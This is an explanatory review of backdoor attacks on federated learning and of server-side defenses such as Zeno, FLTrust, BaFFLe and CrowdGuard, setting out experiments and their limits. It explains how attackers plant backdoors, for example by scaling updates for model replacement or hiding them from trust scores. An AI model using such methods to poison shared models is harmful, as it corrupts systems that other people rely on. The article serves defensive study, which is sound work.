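# Backdoor defenses in federated learning that depend on auxiliary data, client data distributions or one type of attack

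## How backdoors enter federated learning and what a defense can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for data like typed messages and personal photos, which are useful for training but which people would rather not upload.

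In federated learning, the server never receives the clients' training data, so it cannot check them. A dishonest client can plant a backdoor in the shared model by training on mislabelled examples or by altering its own model directly. The shared model then gives the attacker's label to inputs the attacker has chosen and treats other inputs as before. Researchers have proposed many defenses, and *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing attacks and defenses, implements 17 of them. Many of these defenses depend on a condition that may not hold in a given system, and the conditions come from what the server can and cannot observe during training.

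### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round t the server picks some clients at random and broadcasts the current global model wₜ to them, which is just a long list of numbers. Each picked client i starts from wₜ, trains on its own data for one or more passes, and ends up with its own model wᵢ. It returns the client update, Δᵢ = wᵢ − wₜ. The server then aggregates the updates. Under FedAvg, the standard rule, which comes from McMahan and colleagues, it adds their weighted average to the old model:

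wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) Δᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of training examples client i holds, and n is the total for the clients in that round. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins.

Weighting by dataset size is vulnerable because the server has to trust the nᵢ each client reports. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) notes that a compromised client can lie about nᵢ to gain influence. Dao and colleagues therefore give every client the same weight, 1/K for K clients in the round. Many experiments also multiply the average by a server learning rate η. With η = 1, the new model is the plain average of the clients' models, and a smaller η reduces every client's influence, honest or not.

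### What a backdoor has to achieve

An attacker has two goals at once, and Nguyen and colleagues express them as a sum to minimize. In slightly tidied notation it is:

Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(φ(x)), τ(y))

L measures how far the output of the model f is from the desired label. The first sum runs over ordinary inputs x with their true labels y. The second runs over backdoored inputs, where φ(x) is the input with the trigger in it and τ(y) is the label the attacker wants. If the trigger is already in the picture, φ leaves x unchanged.

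Experimenters report one number for each goal. Main-task accuracy is the accuracy on ordinary test inputs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of backdoored test inputs that receive the attacker's label. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a systematic review with its own experiments, excludes inputs that already belong to the attacker's class. This exclusion matters when ASR is low. In an experiment in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), the paper that started this line of work, an attack that failed completely still scored 10%, because a tenth of the test images were birds and "bird" was the attacker's label.

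ASR also varies from round to round, so Dao and colleagues average it over the last 30 rounds of the attack. They also report a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack stops during which ASR stays above 50%. An experimenter can compute these measures, but a real server cannot because it does not know the trigger. The server can compute main-task accuracy if it has test data, but a well-made backdoor hardly changes it.

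### Four kinds of backdoor

The simplest trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a small white patch in the corner of an image. Every malicious client adds the same patch to some of its training images and gives them the attacker's label, so the model learns to associate the patch with that label. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, Dao and colleagues use a 5×5-pixel patch, which covers about 2% of the image. To use the backdoor, the attacker has to add the patch to the input again.

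A second design splits the pattern among the clients. Each malicious client trains on one piece, and the attacker later presents the whole. This is the distributed backdoor attack, usually shortened to DBA. It has a reputation for being stronger and stealthier than a single attacker with the full pattern, and Dao and colleagues describe it as activating only when all the necessary pieces are present. Lian and colleagues tested both claims in 875 paired runs and neither held up very well:

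- The original comparison changed two things at once, because splitting the pattern also meant using more attackers. Adding attackers raised ASR by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. Splitting the pattern among the same attackers, with both versions tuned equally, changed it by anything from −16.5 to +18.5 points.
- The pieces mostly worked alone. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the full pattern's ASR, and no model needed all of them.

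These runs cover only patch triggers on images under FedAvg, but they are direct evidence against the "all pieces needed" description. A defense tested only on the full pattern can therefore miss several smaller triggers that work without it.

Other backdoors need no added pattern. A semantic backdoor uses a natural feature of the input as its trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a classifier label green cars as birds, and made a word predictor finish certain sentences with a chosen word. *XMAM* (2022), a paper on detecting such attacks, notes that a pattern trigger requires the attacker to alter data both in training and in use, while a semantic backdoor works on unaltered inputs, so ordinary users can trigger it unknowingly. Attackers can also fake natural features, as in *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), which uses an image-editing model to make people in training photos appear to wear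 black sunglasses.

Edge-case backdoors apply the same idea to rare inputs. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) defines an edge-case set as examples whose probability under the normal data distribution is small but above zero. The examples it used included photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not occur in CIFAR-10, labelled "truck", and sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records labelled "1". Rarity helps the attacker because few honest clients hold similar, correctly labelled examples that would train the backdoor away. When honest clients were given half of the edge-case examples with correct labels, the attack got weaker but stayed fairly strong.

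The last kind uses an optimized trigger. The attacker searches for a pattern that already tends to make the current global model misclassify images, rather than choosing one in advance. The benchmark by Dao and colleagues includes two such attacks. A3FL tunes a small patch, and IBA trains a separate network that produces the change to the image. Against plain FedAvg on CIFAR-10, A3FL reached an ASR of 97% and IBA 100%, compared with 58% for a fixed patch. On small greyscale images of handwritten characters, A3FL lost its advantage over the fixed patch (60% against 65%), probably because such images leave less room for the search. IBA's trigger already had an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any client had submitted a poisoned update. Filtering client updates cannot remove that part of the effect, because it comes from a weakness in the honestly trained model.

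### One round or many

Averaging gives honest clients some protection. Suppose ten clients take part in a round with equal weight (and η = 1), and one of them is malicious. The new model is wₜ + (Δ₁ + … + Δ₁₀)/10. If the attacker has trained a local model X with a working backdoor, its update moves the global model only a tenth of the way from wₜ to X. Later rounds of honest training undo much of that. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that simply poisoning the training data was slow for this reason, and that the backdoor soon faded from the global model.

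Early attacks got around the dilution by enlarging the update. If the attacker multiplies its update by ten, the division by ten cancels out. Late in training the honest updates also roughly cancel one another, so the global model lands close to X. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. Their averaging rule gave each client a weight of 1/100, so the attacker had to multiply its update by 100. One attacker in one round then raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, after which it slowly declined, while main-task accuracy stayed the same. The test was narrow, because they measured each backdoor's success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three held-out photographs.

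This is a single-shot attack, which takes place in one training round and usually uses enlarged updates. In a multi-shot attack, malicious clients contribute over many rounds, and *XMAM* notes that a colluding group can then succeed without model replacement. An enlarged update is unusually long, whereas a multi-shot attacker can send updates of ordinary size and let the effect build up. Wang and colleagues found that attackers could insert an edge-case backdoor even when they took part very rarely, provided training ran for long enough.

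Experimenters also have to decide when the attackers get their turn. Some schedule one at a fixed frequency, say every tenth round. Others let the server draw clients at random, as a real system would, and accept whatever comes. In the main setting of Dao and colleagues the attacker controls 10 of 100 clients and the server draws 10 per round, so the average is one attacker per round. The average hides a lot of variation:

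| Attackers drawn in a round | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| None | about 33% |
| One | about 41% |
| Two or more | about 26% |

If a server draws ten clients at random from a pool of 100, 90 of them honest, the chance that all ten are honest is C(90,10)/C(100,10) ≈ 0.33. A defense that removes one client every round will therefore remove an honest one in at least 33% of rounds. Random selection also makes attacks harder, so results with random selection are a poor guide to results when every attacker takes part in every round, and vice versa. According to Lian and colleagues, the original image experiments on split patterns forced every attacker into every round of a multi-shot attack. With random selection, Dao and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 38% for the split pattern on CIFAR-10, against 58% for a fixed pattern with the same number of pixels. On the handwritten characters,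 the split pattern did not work (0.2% against 65%).

### How the clients' data differ

Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when all clients draw independently from one distribution. McMahan and colleagues create IID data by shuffling a dataset and dividing it randomly among clients, so that any client's training loss is, on average, the loss on the whole dataset. When the clients' distributions differ, the data are non-IID. This is normal in federated learning, because each phone's data reflect its user's habits. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes differences in labels (one client has mostly cat images), in features (two people write the same digit differently) and in quantity.

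Some datasets are already grouped by person, such as handwriting sorted by writer or posts sorted by Reddit user. CIFAR-10 isn't, so experimenters have to choose how to divide it unevenly among clients. McMahan and colleagues sorted handwritten digits by label and gave each client two blocks, which left most clients with only two of the ten digits. Later work on backdoors mostly uses one of two smoother schemes.

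The more common way to split the data uses a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of shares that add up to one. For each class, the experimenter draws one share per client and divides the images of that class by those shares. A small value of the parameter α gives a few clients nearly all the images of a class, while a large value gives every client about the same number. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 0.9, while Wang and colleagues and Dao and colleagues used 0.5. Defenses tested at different values of α have faced problems of different difficulty, even when the data is described as "non-IID" in every paper.

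The other scheme sorts clients into one group per label. A training example goes to the group of its own label with probability q, and otherwise to one of the other groups at random. With ten classes, q = 0.1 spreads each label evenly across the groups, which gives IID data. At q = 0.5, the "bird" group receives half of all bird images and each other group receives about 5.6% of them. At q = 1, every client has a single label. Both schemes vary the mix of labels between clients, and the Dirichlet scheme also varies how much data each client has. Neither simulates differences in features, so a good result at α = 0.5 or q = 0.5 does not show how a defense would perform when clients' pictures of the same thing look different.

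Uneven data make malicious updates harder to spot because honest updates also differ more from one another. Wang and colleagues showed this problem with Krum, an aggregation rule that keeps only the update closest to the others. They gave Southwest photographs to the attacker and to ten honest clients. Krum never selected the attacker or any of those ten clients, so it was excluding clients with unusual data whether or not they were malicious.

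### What the server can observe

In the basic protocol, the server receives each client's update every round. It can measure an update's length and direction, compare it with the others and, if it keeps records, follow one client over time. It can also run the resulting global model on any inputs it has. It does not receive the training data, the trigger, the attacker's target label or the number of compromised clients. Dao and colleagues assume such a server, which reads every update but holds no clean data.

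Some systems let the server observe even less, because updates can leak private information. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model whose update reveals exactly which words the user typed. Secure aggregation prevents this leak with cryptography. Clients mask their updates so that the masks cancel when the server adds everything up, and the server learns only the sum ΣΔᵢ. FedAvg needs only the sum, so it works as before. Krum cannot work this way because it has to compare individual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that the server can then neither detect that a malicious model went into the sum nor find out who sent it. The server can still test the global model, alter it or add a little noise to it.

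A defense that can inspect the model may still miss a backdoor. Wang and colleagues proved that if small changes to the inputs can fool a network, then a small change to its weights can install a backdoor, so the update carrying it can be small. The proof assumes a layer at least as wide as the number of examples involved, so it applies only to very large networks or small datasets. They also showed that deciding whether a network mislabels any input is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Some methods could still find most backdoors in practice.

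A defender has to add data or an assumption to what the server receives, and the defense then depends on that data being available or that assumption being true. Some defenses use auxiliary data, meaning any data beyond the client updates. FLTrust, for instance, keeps a small clean dataset on the server and compares each client update with the one computed from this dataset. Other defenses assume something about how data is distributed across clients. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are very similar, on the theory that they belong to one attacker. This is fair to honest clients only if their data differ enough to keep their updates dissimilar. Attack-specific defenses look for a trace that only some attacks leave. Norm clipping, which scales down any update whose norm exceeds a set limit, greatly weakens an enlarged single-shot update but has little effect when a multi-shot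 attacker keeps its updates at ordinary size.

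## Scoring client updates against a trusted server dataset

If the server has a few clean, correctly labelled examples that did not come from the clients, it can use them to check each client update in two ways. It can apply the update and see whether the model improves on those examples, or it can train on the examples itself and see whether the client's update points in a similar direction to its own. FLTrust uses the second method, but the first is older and simpler.

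### Scoring by loss

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, ranked updates by how much each would lower the loss on a few server examples. They were writing about distributed training in general, where some machines may be faulty or hostile, and they stated the score for gradients. Written for client updates, it is:

score(Δᵢ) = L₀(wₜ) − L₀(wₜ + Δᵢ) − λ‖Δᵢ‖²

L₀ is the average loss on the server's examples, so the first two terms measure how much the update would reduce that loss. The last term penalizes large updates, where λ is a small positive constant. The server discards the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It draws its examples only after the updates have arrived, so that nobody can tailor an update to them.

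Most robust aggregation rules of the time required an honest majority. Zeno can work with a single honest client, as long as b, the number of updates it discards, is at least the number of malicious clients. The server therefore needs an upper bound on the number of attackers. It needs little data per round. With 20 workers and four images per round, Zeno trained a CIFAR-10 model about as fast as plain averaging when nobody attacked.

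The length penalty works well against enlarged updates, because multiplying an update by 100 multiplies its penalty by 10,000. A backdoor update of ordinary length is harder to catch. Zeno's score measures the loss only on ordinary inputs, so it does not capture the update's effect on triggered ones. A client that trains mostly on clean images and adds some triggered ones will usually lower the loss on clean images too, and can then score higher than an honest client whose unusual data produce an update that does not lower the loss on the server's examples. Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on label flipping, where a faulty worker replaces each label d with 9 − d. The score can detect this attack because it raises the loss on clean data.

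Zeno's convergence guarantees assume that the server's loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss over the whole training distribution. Xie and colleagues extend the guarantees to workers with different data by assuming that the server holds the entire dataset, as when a coordinator hands out pieces of a job to volunteers. This assumption fails in federated learning, where the server does not have the entire dataset.

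In a 2020 paper on poisoning attacks, Minghong Fang and colleagues proposed a related method in which the server uses validation data to remove suspicious updates each round. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that this removal step failed in many cases, and therefore uses the server's data to weight updates instead.

### How FLTrust weights an update

The service provider collects a root dataset of clean examples, 100 by default, which its own employees could produce and label. Each round then has four steps.

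1. The server trains a copy of the global model wₜ on the root dataset, using the same procedure as the clients. This gives it an update of its own, Δ₀.
2. It gives each client update a trust score, the cosine of the angle between that update and its own, with negative values set to zero: sᵢ = max(0, cᵢ), where cᵢ = ⟨Δᵢ, Δ₀⟩ / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δ₀‖).
3. It rescales every client update to the length of its own: Δ̄ᵢ = (‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δᵢ‖) Δᵢ.
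4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η Σ sᵢ Δ̄ᵢ / Σ sᵢ.

The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The score sets negative values to zero, as the ReLU function does in neural networks, so the paper calls it a ReLU-clipped cosine similarity. The server compares client updates with its own update but does not include its own in the average. The average also doesn't depend on how many examples each client claims to hold, so an attacker gains nothing by lying about that number.

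Rescaling shortens long updates and lengthens short ones, on the theory that short updates more often come from honest clients. An attacker can exploit the lengthening. *XMAM* describes attackers who shrink their updates to make them less conspicuous, and FLTrust would scale those updates back up.

Suppose four clients take part in a round. Two are benign and have ordinary data, one is benign and has rare data, and one is malicious. The cosines below are invented for the example.

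| Client | Cosine with Δ₀ | Trust score | Weight in FLTrust | Weight in a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.8 | 0.8 | 36% | 25% |
| Benign | 0.8 | 0.8 | 36% | 25% |
| Benign, rare data | −0.1 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| Malicious | 0.6 | 0.6 | 27% | 25% |

The scores add up to 2.2, so the malicious client gets 0.6/2.2, or about 27% of the weight. That is slightly more than it would have received with no defense. A client gains weight whenever its score is above the average, here 0.55, and the rare-data client's zero pulls that average down. If the rare-data client had scored 0.8 like the other two, the malicious client would have received 20%. FLTrust's effect on an attacker therefore depends on how well the honest clients match the root dataset, as well as on the attacker's own score.

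Losing the client with rare data could also make an edge-case backdoor easier to plant. Rare examples from honest clients weaken such a backdoor, but those clients' updates may be the least similar to the server's.

### The original experiments

Cao and colleagues used six datasets. Two were versions of MNIST (handwritten digits). MNIST-0.1 had IID clients, and MNIST-0.5 grouped clients by label with q = 0.5. Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CH-MNIST (images of colorectal tissue) also used q = 0.5. The sixth, HAR, had phone-sensor readings from 30 people, each treated as a client. CH-MNIST had 40 clients, and the other four datasets had 100 each. By default, 20% of clients were malicious. Every client took part in every round and made only one training step per round, which is less local training than is usual in federated learning.

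The only backdoor tested was the Scaling attack, in which every malicious client attempts model replacement in every round by multiplying its update by the number of clients. The table gives the error on ordinary inputs (100% minus main-task accuracy) and the ASR.

| Dataset | FedAvg error | FedAvg ASR | FLTrust error | FLTrust ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.5 | 2% | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 100% | 11% | 2% |
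| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 18% | 2% |
| HAR | 4% | 81% | 5% | 1% |
| CH-MNIST | 26% | 20% | 14% | 3% |

FLTrust's ASR was also 0% on MNIST-0.1, so it never went above 3%. Two of the FedAvg results that make this look like a very large improvement are not really backdoors. Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten equally common classes, so a model that gives every image the same label has an error of 90%. FedAvg had that error and an ASR of 100% on both datasets, so the attack had apparently made the model give every image the attacker's label. The likely cause is that 20 attackers at once used a multiplier large enough for a single attacker to replace the model.

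The multiplier has no effect against FLTrust, because step 3 rescales every update to the length of Δ₀, so sending 100Δ is the same as sending Δ. This leaves an ordinary multi-shot attack by a fifth of the clients, and the low ASR is some evidence that FLTrust withstands it. But the paper has no FedAvg run in which the attackers left their updates at normal size, so it is hard to know how much of the low ASR came from FLTrust and how much from honest clients diluting a weak attack.

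Cao and colleagues also removed parts of FLTrust one at a time on MNIST-0.5, and these runs help to separate the steps:

- **No rescaling.** Under the Scaling attack, the error rose to 94%, and the ASR was 8%. The trust scores were still in use, so they had not kept the malicious updates out. Rescaling did most of the work.
- **Rescaling only long updates.** The ASR was 1% and the error 6%, almost the same as for the full method. FLTrust could therefore stop lengthening short updates at little cost in this setting.
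- **Keeping negative scores.** The error rose from 5% to 28% with no attack at all. This could only happen if honest clients sometimes had negative cosines, so the full method must have been giving some of them zero weight. The rare-data client in the example is not far-fetched.
- **Including the server's update with a score of 1.** The error was 7% without an attack but 94% under an attack designed for FLTrust.
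- **Using only the root dataset.** A server that ignored the clients and trained on its own 100 examples had an error of 21%, against 5% for FLTrust. The clients' data are worth having even though some of the clients are malicious.

The other attacks in the paper were meant to reduce the model's overall accuracy. One flipped labels, two were designed to defeat earlier aggregation rules (Krum, trimmed mean and the median), and one was an adaptive attack in which the attacker knew everything about FLTrust, including the server's update. The attacker used this knowledge to choose malicious updates that would push the global model furthest from the direction it would have moved without the attack. Under all of these attacks, FLTrust's error stayed within 4 percentage points of FedAvg's error without an attack.

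An adaptive backdoor attacker would keep its update closely aligned with the server's update Δ₀ and hide the backdoor in the component orthogonal to Δ₀, which barely lowers the cosine similarity when it is a small part of the update. Cao and colleagues did not test this attack, although they acknowledge that stronger attacks on FLTrust may exist.

### When the root dataset is biased

In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues drew the root dataset's 100 examples at random from the same pool as the clients' data. They then made the dataset less representative by taking a growing share of it from a single class. The table shows the error with no attack and under the adaptive attack.

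| Share of root data from one class | MNIST-0.5, no attack | MNIST-0.5, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (unbiased) | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 20% | 5% | 7% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

FLTrust tolerated a moderate bias in the server's dataset. With 40 of the 100 examples from one class, the error on MNIST-0.5 was at most 8% under any attack. With 60 from one class, the CIFAR-10 model still trained almost normally without an attack, but the adaptive attack raised the error to 68% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on Fashion-MNIST. A provider that checked only the model's accuracy in an attack-free trial would miss this weakness.

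The Scaling attack's ASR never exceeded 6% on any dataset, even when one class made up as much as 80% of the root dataset. Some of these low figures are weak evidence for the defense, though. On CIFAR-10 at 80%, the ASR was 0% but the error was 90%, so the model had stopped working. The experiment also varied only the share of one class, which on the image datasets was not the attacker's target class. It did not test a root dataset with too many or too few examples of the target class, or one whose images look different from the clients' images of the same things.

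### What the theorem bounds

Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far FLTrust's model can end up from w*, the best possible model for the main task. They state it for any number of malicious clients. With a learning rate η, and with one training step per round, it is:

‖wₜ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖ + 12ηS/ρ

The first term is meant to shrink as training goes on, which leaves the second as the final error. S measures how far the server's gradient may be off because it comes from a small sample (the paper writes this as Δ₁, which has nothing to do with a client update):

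S = σ₁ √(2/|D₀|) √(d ln 6 + ln(3/δ))

|D₀| is the size of the root dataset, d is the number of parameters, δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, and σ₁ describes how much the gradient varies from example to example in any one direction.

The assumptions exclude most uses. The expected loss must be strongly convex, shaped roughly like a bowl with a single lowest point, which a neural network's loss is not. Every client's data and the root data must also be independent samples from one distribution (IID), but five of the six datasets in the experiments were non-IID.

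Even where the assumptions hold, the bound is very loose. With 100 root examples and a small network of 100,000 parameters, d ln 6 is about 179,000 and its square root about 423, while √(2/100) is about 0.14, so S is about 60σ₁. To bring S down to σ₁, the server would need roughly 360,000 root examples, six times the size of the MNIST training set.

There is a worse problem in the first term, which shrinks only if 1 − ρ is below 1. Write μ and β for the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. The proof sets η = μ/(2β²), and then:

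1 − ρ = √(1 − μ²/(4β²)) + μ/β + a positive sampling term

Since μ/β lies between 0 and 1, the first two parts add up to more than 1. If μ/β = 0.1, they sum to about 1.099, so the first term grows by about 10% per round. Choosing another learning rate does not help, because one step of the proof allows the combined update to differ from the true gradient by twice the gradient's length, so the update can point uphill. The paper's final limit on the distance requires |1 − ρ| < 1, which never holds. The theorem as stated therefore guarantees nothing about where training ends, although FLTrust may still work well in practice.

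A corrected proof would show that the model is near w*, which is defined by ordinary inputs. A model near w* can still have a backdoor, because small changes to a large network's weights can be enough to install one, as Wang and colleagues proved.

### Later tests

Some later papers criticize FLTrust without testing it. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues (2025) write that attackers can get around FLTrust by imitating honest behaviour, but they do not include it among the seven methods they compare with their own. Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues, in *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, call its need for representative clean data unrealistic. Two papers from October 2026 did test FLTrust against backdoors, with very different results.

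*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) tested this defense on sketches in ten classes. Ten clients with non-IID data spent 50 rounds training only the last layer of a network that already classified 97.5% of such sketches correctly. Malicious clients added a 32-pixel white pattern to 20% of their images and labelled them "donut", but did not enlarge their updates. The root dataset was 1,000 sketches left over from the earlier training.

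| Malicious clients | ASR, FedAvg | ASR, FLTrust | Attackers' weight, FedAvg | Attackers' weight, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.9% | 1.8% | 34.3% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 31.3% | 4.0% | 50.1% | 26.6% |
| 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 100% | 100% |

FLTrust did well in this comparison, which the original paper lacked. All ten clients had a positive trust score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded any of them. But when 30% or 50% of clients were malicious, honest clients averaged about 0.42 and malicious ones about 0.16 to 0.22, so the attackers lost roughly half their weight. The ASR fell by more than that, and Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute the rest of the drop to rescaling. With half the clients malicious, the ASR was still rising slowly when training stopped, from 3.0% at round 40 to 4.0% at round 50. With every client malicious, the model still classified 96.5% of ordinary sketches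 correctly.

The attack was fairly weak, however. Clients could change only the last layer, so the attackers had to rely on features the network already computed, which Perifanis and Pavlidis note makes a backdoor harder to plant. Even when every client was malicious and there was no defense, the ASR was only 55%.

Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, let clients train the whole network and found much less protection. Their task was intrusion detection, or classifying records of network traffic as harmless or as one of several kinds of attack. Usually two of the ten clients were malicious, and the server had at least 1,024 clean records that no client held. The trigger, a constant added to the first few features of a record, was meant to make the model label malicious traffic "benign". The attackers also sent updates with reversed signs, so this was not a test of the backdoor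 alone.

With a large trigger, FLTrust's ASR was 93%, against 95% for FedAvg. FLTrust also raised the main-task score, averaged over all classes, from 0.30 to 0.63, so a provider that looked only at that score would think the defense was working. When Tusar and Sazid varied only the size of the trigger, FLTrust lowered the ASR from 40% to 23% for the smallest one, but by four times that size every method's ASR was close to 100%. This fits Perifanis and Pavlidis's result, since in both cases FLTrust helped against a backdoor that was already weak without it.

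Uneven client data do not explain the failure. With a medium trigger, FLTrust's ASR was 86% at Dirichlet α = 0.1, where clients differ most, and 98% at α = 10, where they are nearly alike. FedAvg's was 100% and 98%. On a second collection of traffic records, FLTrust reduced the ASR from almost 100% to 59%, but on a third, the ASR ended up near 100% under every defense. These figures are rough, because results varied a lot between the six repetitions of each experiment and training lasted only three to five rounds in the two main settings. *FLAIN* (2024), a paper on another defense, reports a different problem with uneven data. At α = 0.5, FLTrust gave some protection against a split-pattern backdoor on handwritten characters but lost a significant part of its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

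Tusar and Sazid also tried to improve the score with their own method, RepGuard, which runs the root examples through each client's model and compares the resulting features with those from a model trained on the root dataset. It also uses the client model's outputs and its accuracy on the root examples, and drops the lowest-scoring clients. At α = 0.1, RepGuard lowered the ASR to 48%, compared with 86% for FLTrust, but against the large trigger it did no better than FedAvg (97%).

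RepGuard then received the attacker's exact trigger, so that it could add the trigger to root examples and penalize any client whose model changed its prediction. With a medium trigger, the ASR fell from 49% to 12%. No real server would have the trigger, but the result suggests that trust scores can miss backdoors because the root examples normally contain no trigger. A client's model can agree with the server's on all of them and still have a backdoor.

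## Testing and repairing the model with clean data

The missing trigger causes the same problem when a defender runs the model itself on clean examples. Some defenders do this to detect a backdoor before they accept a new model, and others do it to find and disable the parts of the network responsible for one.

### Why clean accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

If a backdoor changes a model's predictions only on images with a white patch in the corner, a tester cannot detect it from the model's predictions on clean images, however many there are.

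The trigger of a semantic backdoor occurs naturally, so it may appear in the test data. If it appears in 0.1% of inputs, a test set of 1,000 examples contains one such input on average, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The tester would need about 3,000 examples for a 95% chance of having at least one. Even if the test set included the trigger, the tester would probably not notice the backdoor, because one wrong answer in 1,000 lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while the sampling error of a 90% accuracy measured on 1,000 examples is about one point.

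Defenders who test a model on clean data rely on side effects of the backdoor. Training a backdoor changes the model's weights, which may change how the model handles ordinary inputs even if its overall accuracy stays the same. It might make more mistakes in one class, become less confident in its correct answers, or produce unusual values in its hidden layers (those between input and output).

### BaFFLe: clients vote on class errors

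*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) looks for changes in the global model's mistakes. The server aggregates the client updates as usual and sends the new global model to ten randomly chosen clients, who test it on their private data and vote on whether to accept it. The server can also vote if it has its own data. The method works with secure aggregation because nobody has to inspect individual updates.

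For every class, each client measures the share of its examples that belong to the class but that the model labels as something else, and the share that the model wrongly assigns to the class. The client works out how much each share changed between the previous global model and the new one. It then compares these changes with those between recently accepted models, using the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is relative to its nearest neighbours. If the new change is more isolated than the recent ones were on average, the client votes to reject the new model. When enough clients vote to reject (five of the ten, in the main tests), the server discards the whole round and goes back to the previous model.

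In the experiments, a single client carried out a model replacement attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack made the model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds, and no validating client had such pictures. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, it made the model give an entire class another label, which is much easier to detect from class errors. The table gives the results when only clients voted and they held 90% of the CIFAR-10 data or 99% of the FEMNIST data.

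| Earlier changes compared | CIFAR-10, attacks missed | CIFAR-10, honest rounds rejected | FEMNIST, attacks missed | FEMNIST, honest rounds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.7% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Andreina and colleagues chose 20 after seeing these results. The operator of a real server could not choose this way, because they would not know which rounds contain an attack, and a poor choice can make the defense useless. The clients' varied data did help, though. With the same setting on CIFAR-10, a server voting alone rejected 11% to 19% of honest rounds.

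They also tested an attacker who knew the method and adjusted its update until the update passed the check on the attacker's own data. Client voting missed 11% of these attacks in one of three data splits and none in the other two. The 11% is a rough estimate, since it is probably one attack out of nine, but the result supports their argument that an attacker cannot easily tune a model to pass on data the attacker has never seen.

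The survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists three weaknesses of BaFFLe, and they hold up unevenly against the original paper:

- **It needs data containing the trigger.** The CIFAR-10 experiment contradicts this, since the validating clients had no such data and still detected the attack.
- **It does not work with non-IID data and few clients.** The paper neither confirms nor refutes this. Its data were non-IID, but only mildly (Dirichlet α = 0.9), and the smallest system had 100 clients. There is reason to expect trouble in a smaller one, because a client with no examples of a class cannot measure that class's errors.
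- **It is not effective against continuous attacks.** The experiments left at least five rounds between attacks, so they do not answer this. But the design has an obvious problem here. When 10 of 100 clients are malicious and ten take part per round, about two-thirds of rounds include an attacker, and BaFFLe would throw away every round in which it caught one.

Malicious clients can also serve as validators and vote on the model. In the adaptive tests, up to five of the ten validators misjudged a poisoned model, so Andreina and colleagues calculated that BaFFLe can tolerate at most three malicious validators out of ten. If 20% of a large population of clients is malicious, a random panel of ten will include four or more of them about 12% of the time.

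A rival group, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), later tested BaFFLe in *CrowdGuard* against an attack called constrain-and-scale, which adds a term to the attacker's training loss that keeps the poisoned model close to honest behaviour. BaFFLe left the ASR at 80%. They attribute this to its reliance on final predictions, which a careful attacker keeps normal. That is plausible, but the immaturity of the model may also have contributed. They started the attack-free warm-up at round 100 and made it only 30 rounds long. When Andreina and colleagues trained from scratch, they waited until about round 500 because class errors change too much in early rounds for a stable comparison.

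### CrowdGuard: clients inspect hidden layers

In CrowdGuard, Rieger and colleagues instead have clients examine one another's models before aggregation. Each client selected for the round receives all the other clients' models and runs them on its own training data. Sharing models this way would normally be a serious privacy leak, so the models stay inside secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. CrowdGuard's threat model assumes that the enclaves work and excludes attacks on them.

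For each example and each layer, the client's enclave measures the distance between the output of the global model and the output of the local model under inspection. It divides this by the same distance for the client's own model. If the ratio is r, the enclave records (r − 1)², with a minus sign when r is below 1. A ratio of 1.5 gives 0.25 and a ratio of 3 gives 4, so squaring makes large differences stand out. The enclave averages these values separately for each label. It does the whole calculation once with Euclidean distance and once with cosine distance.

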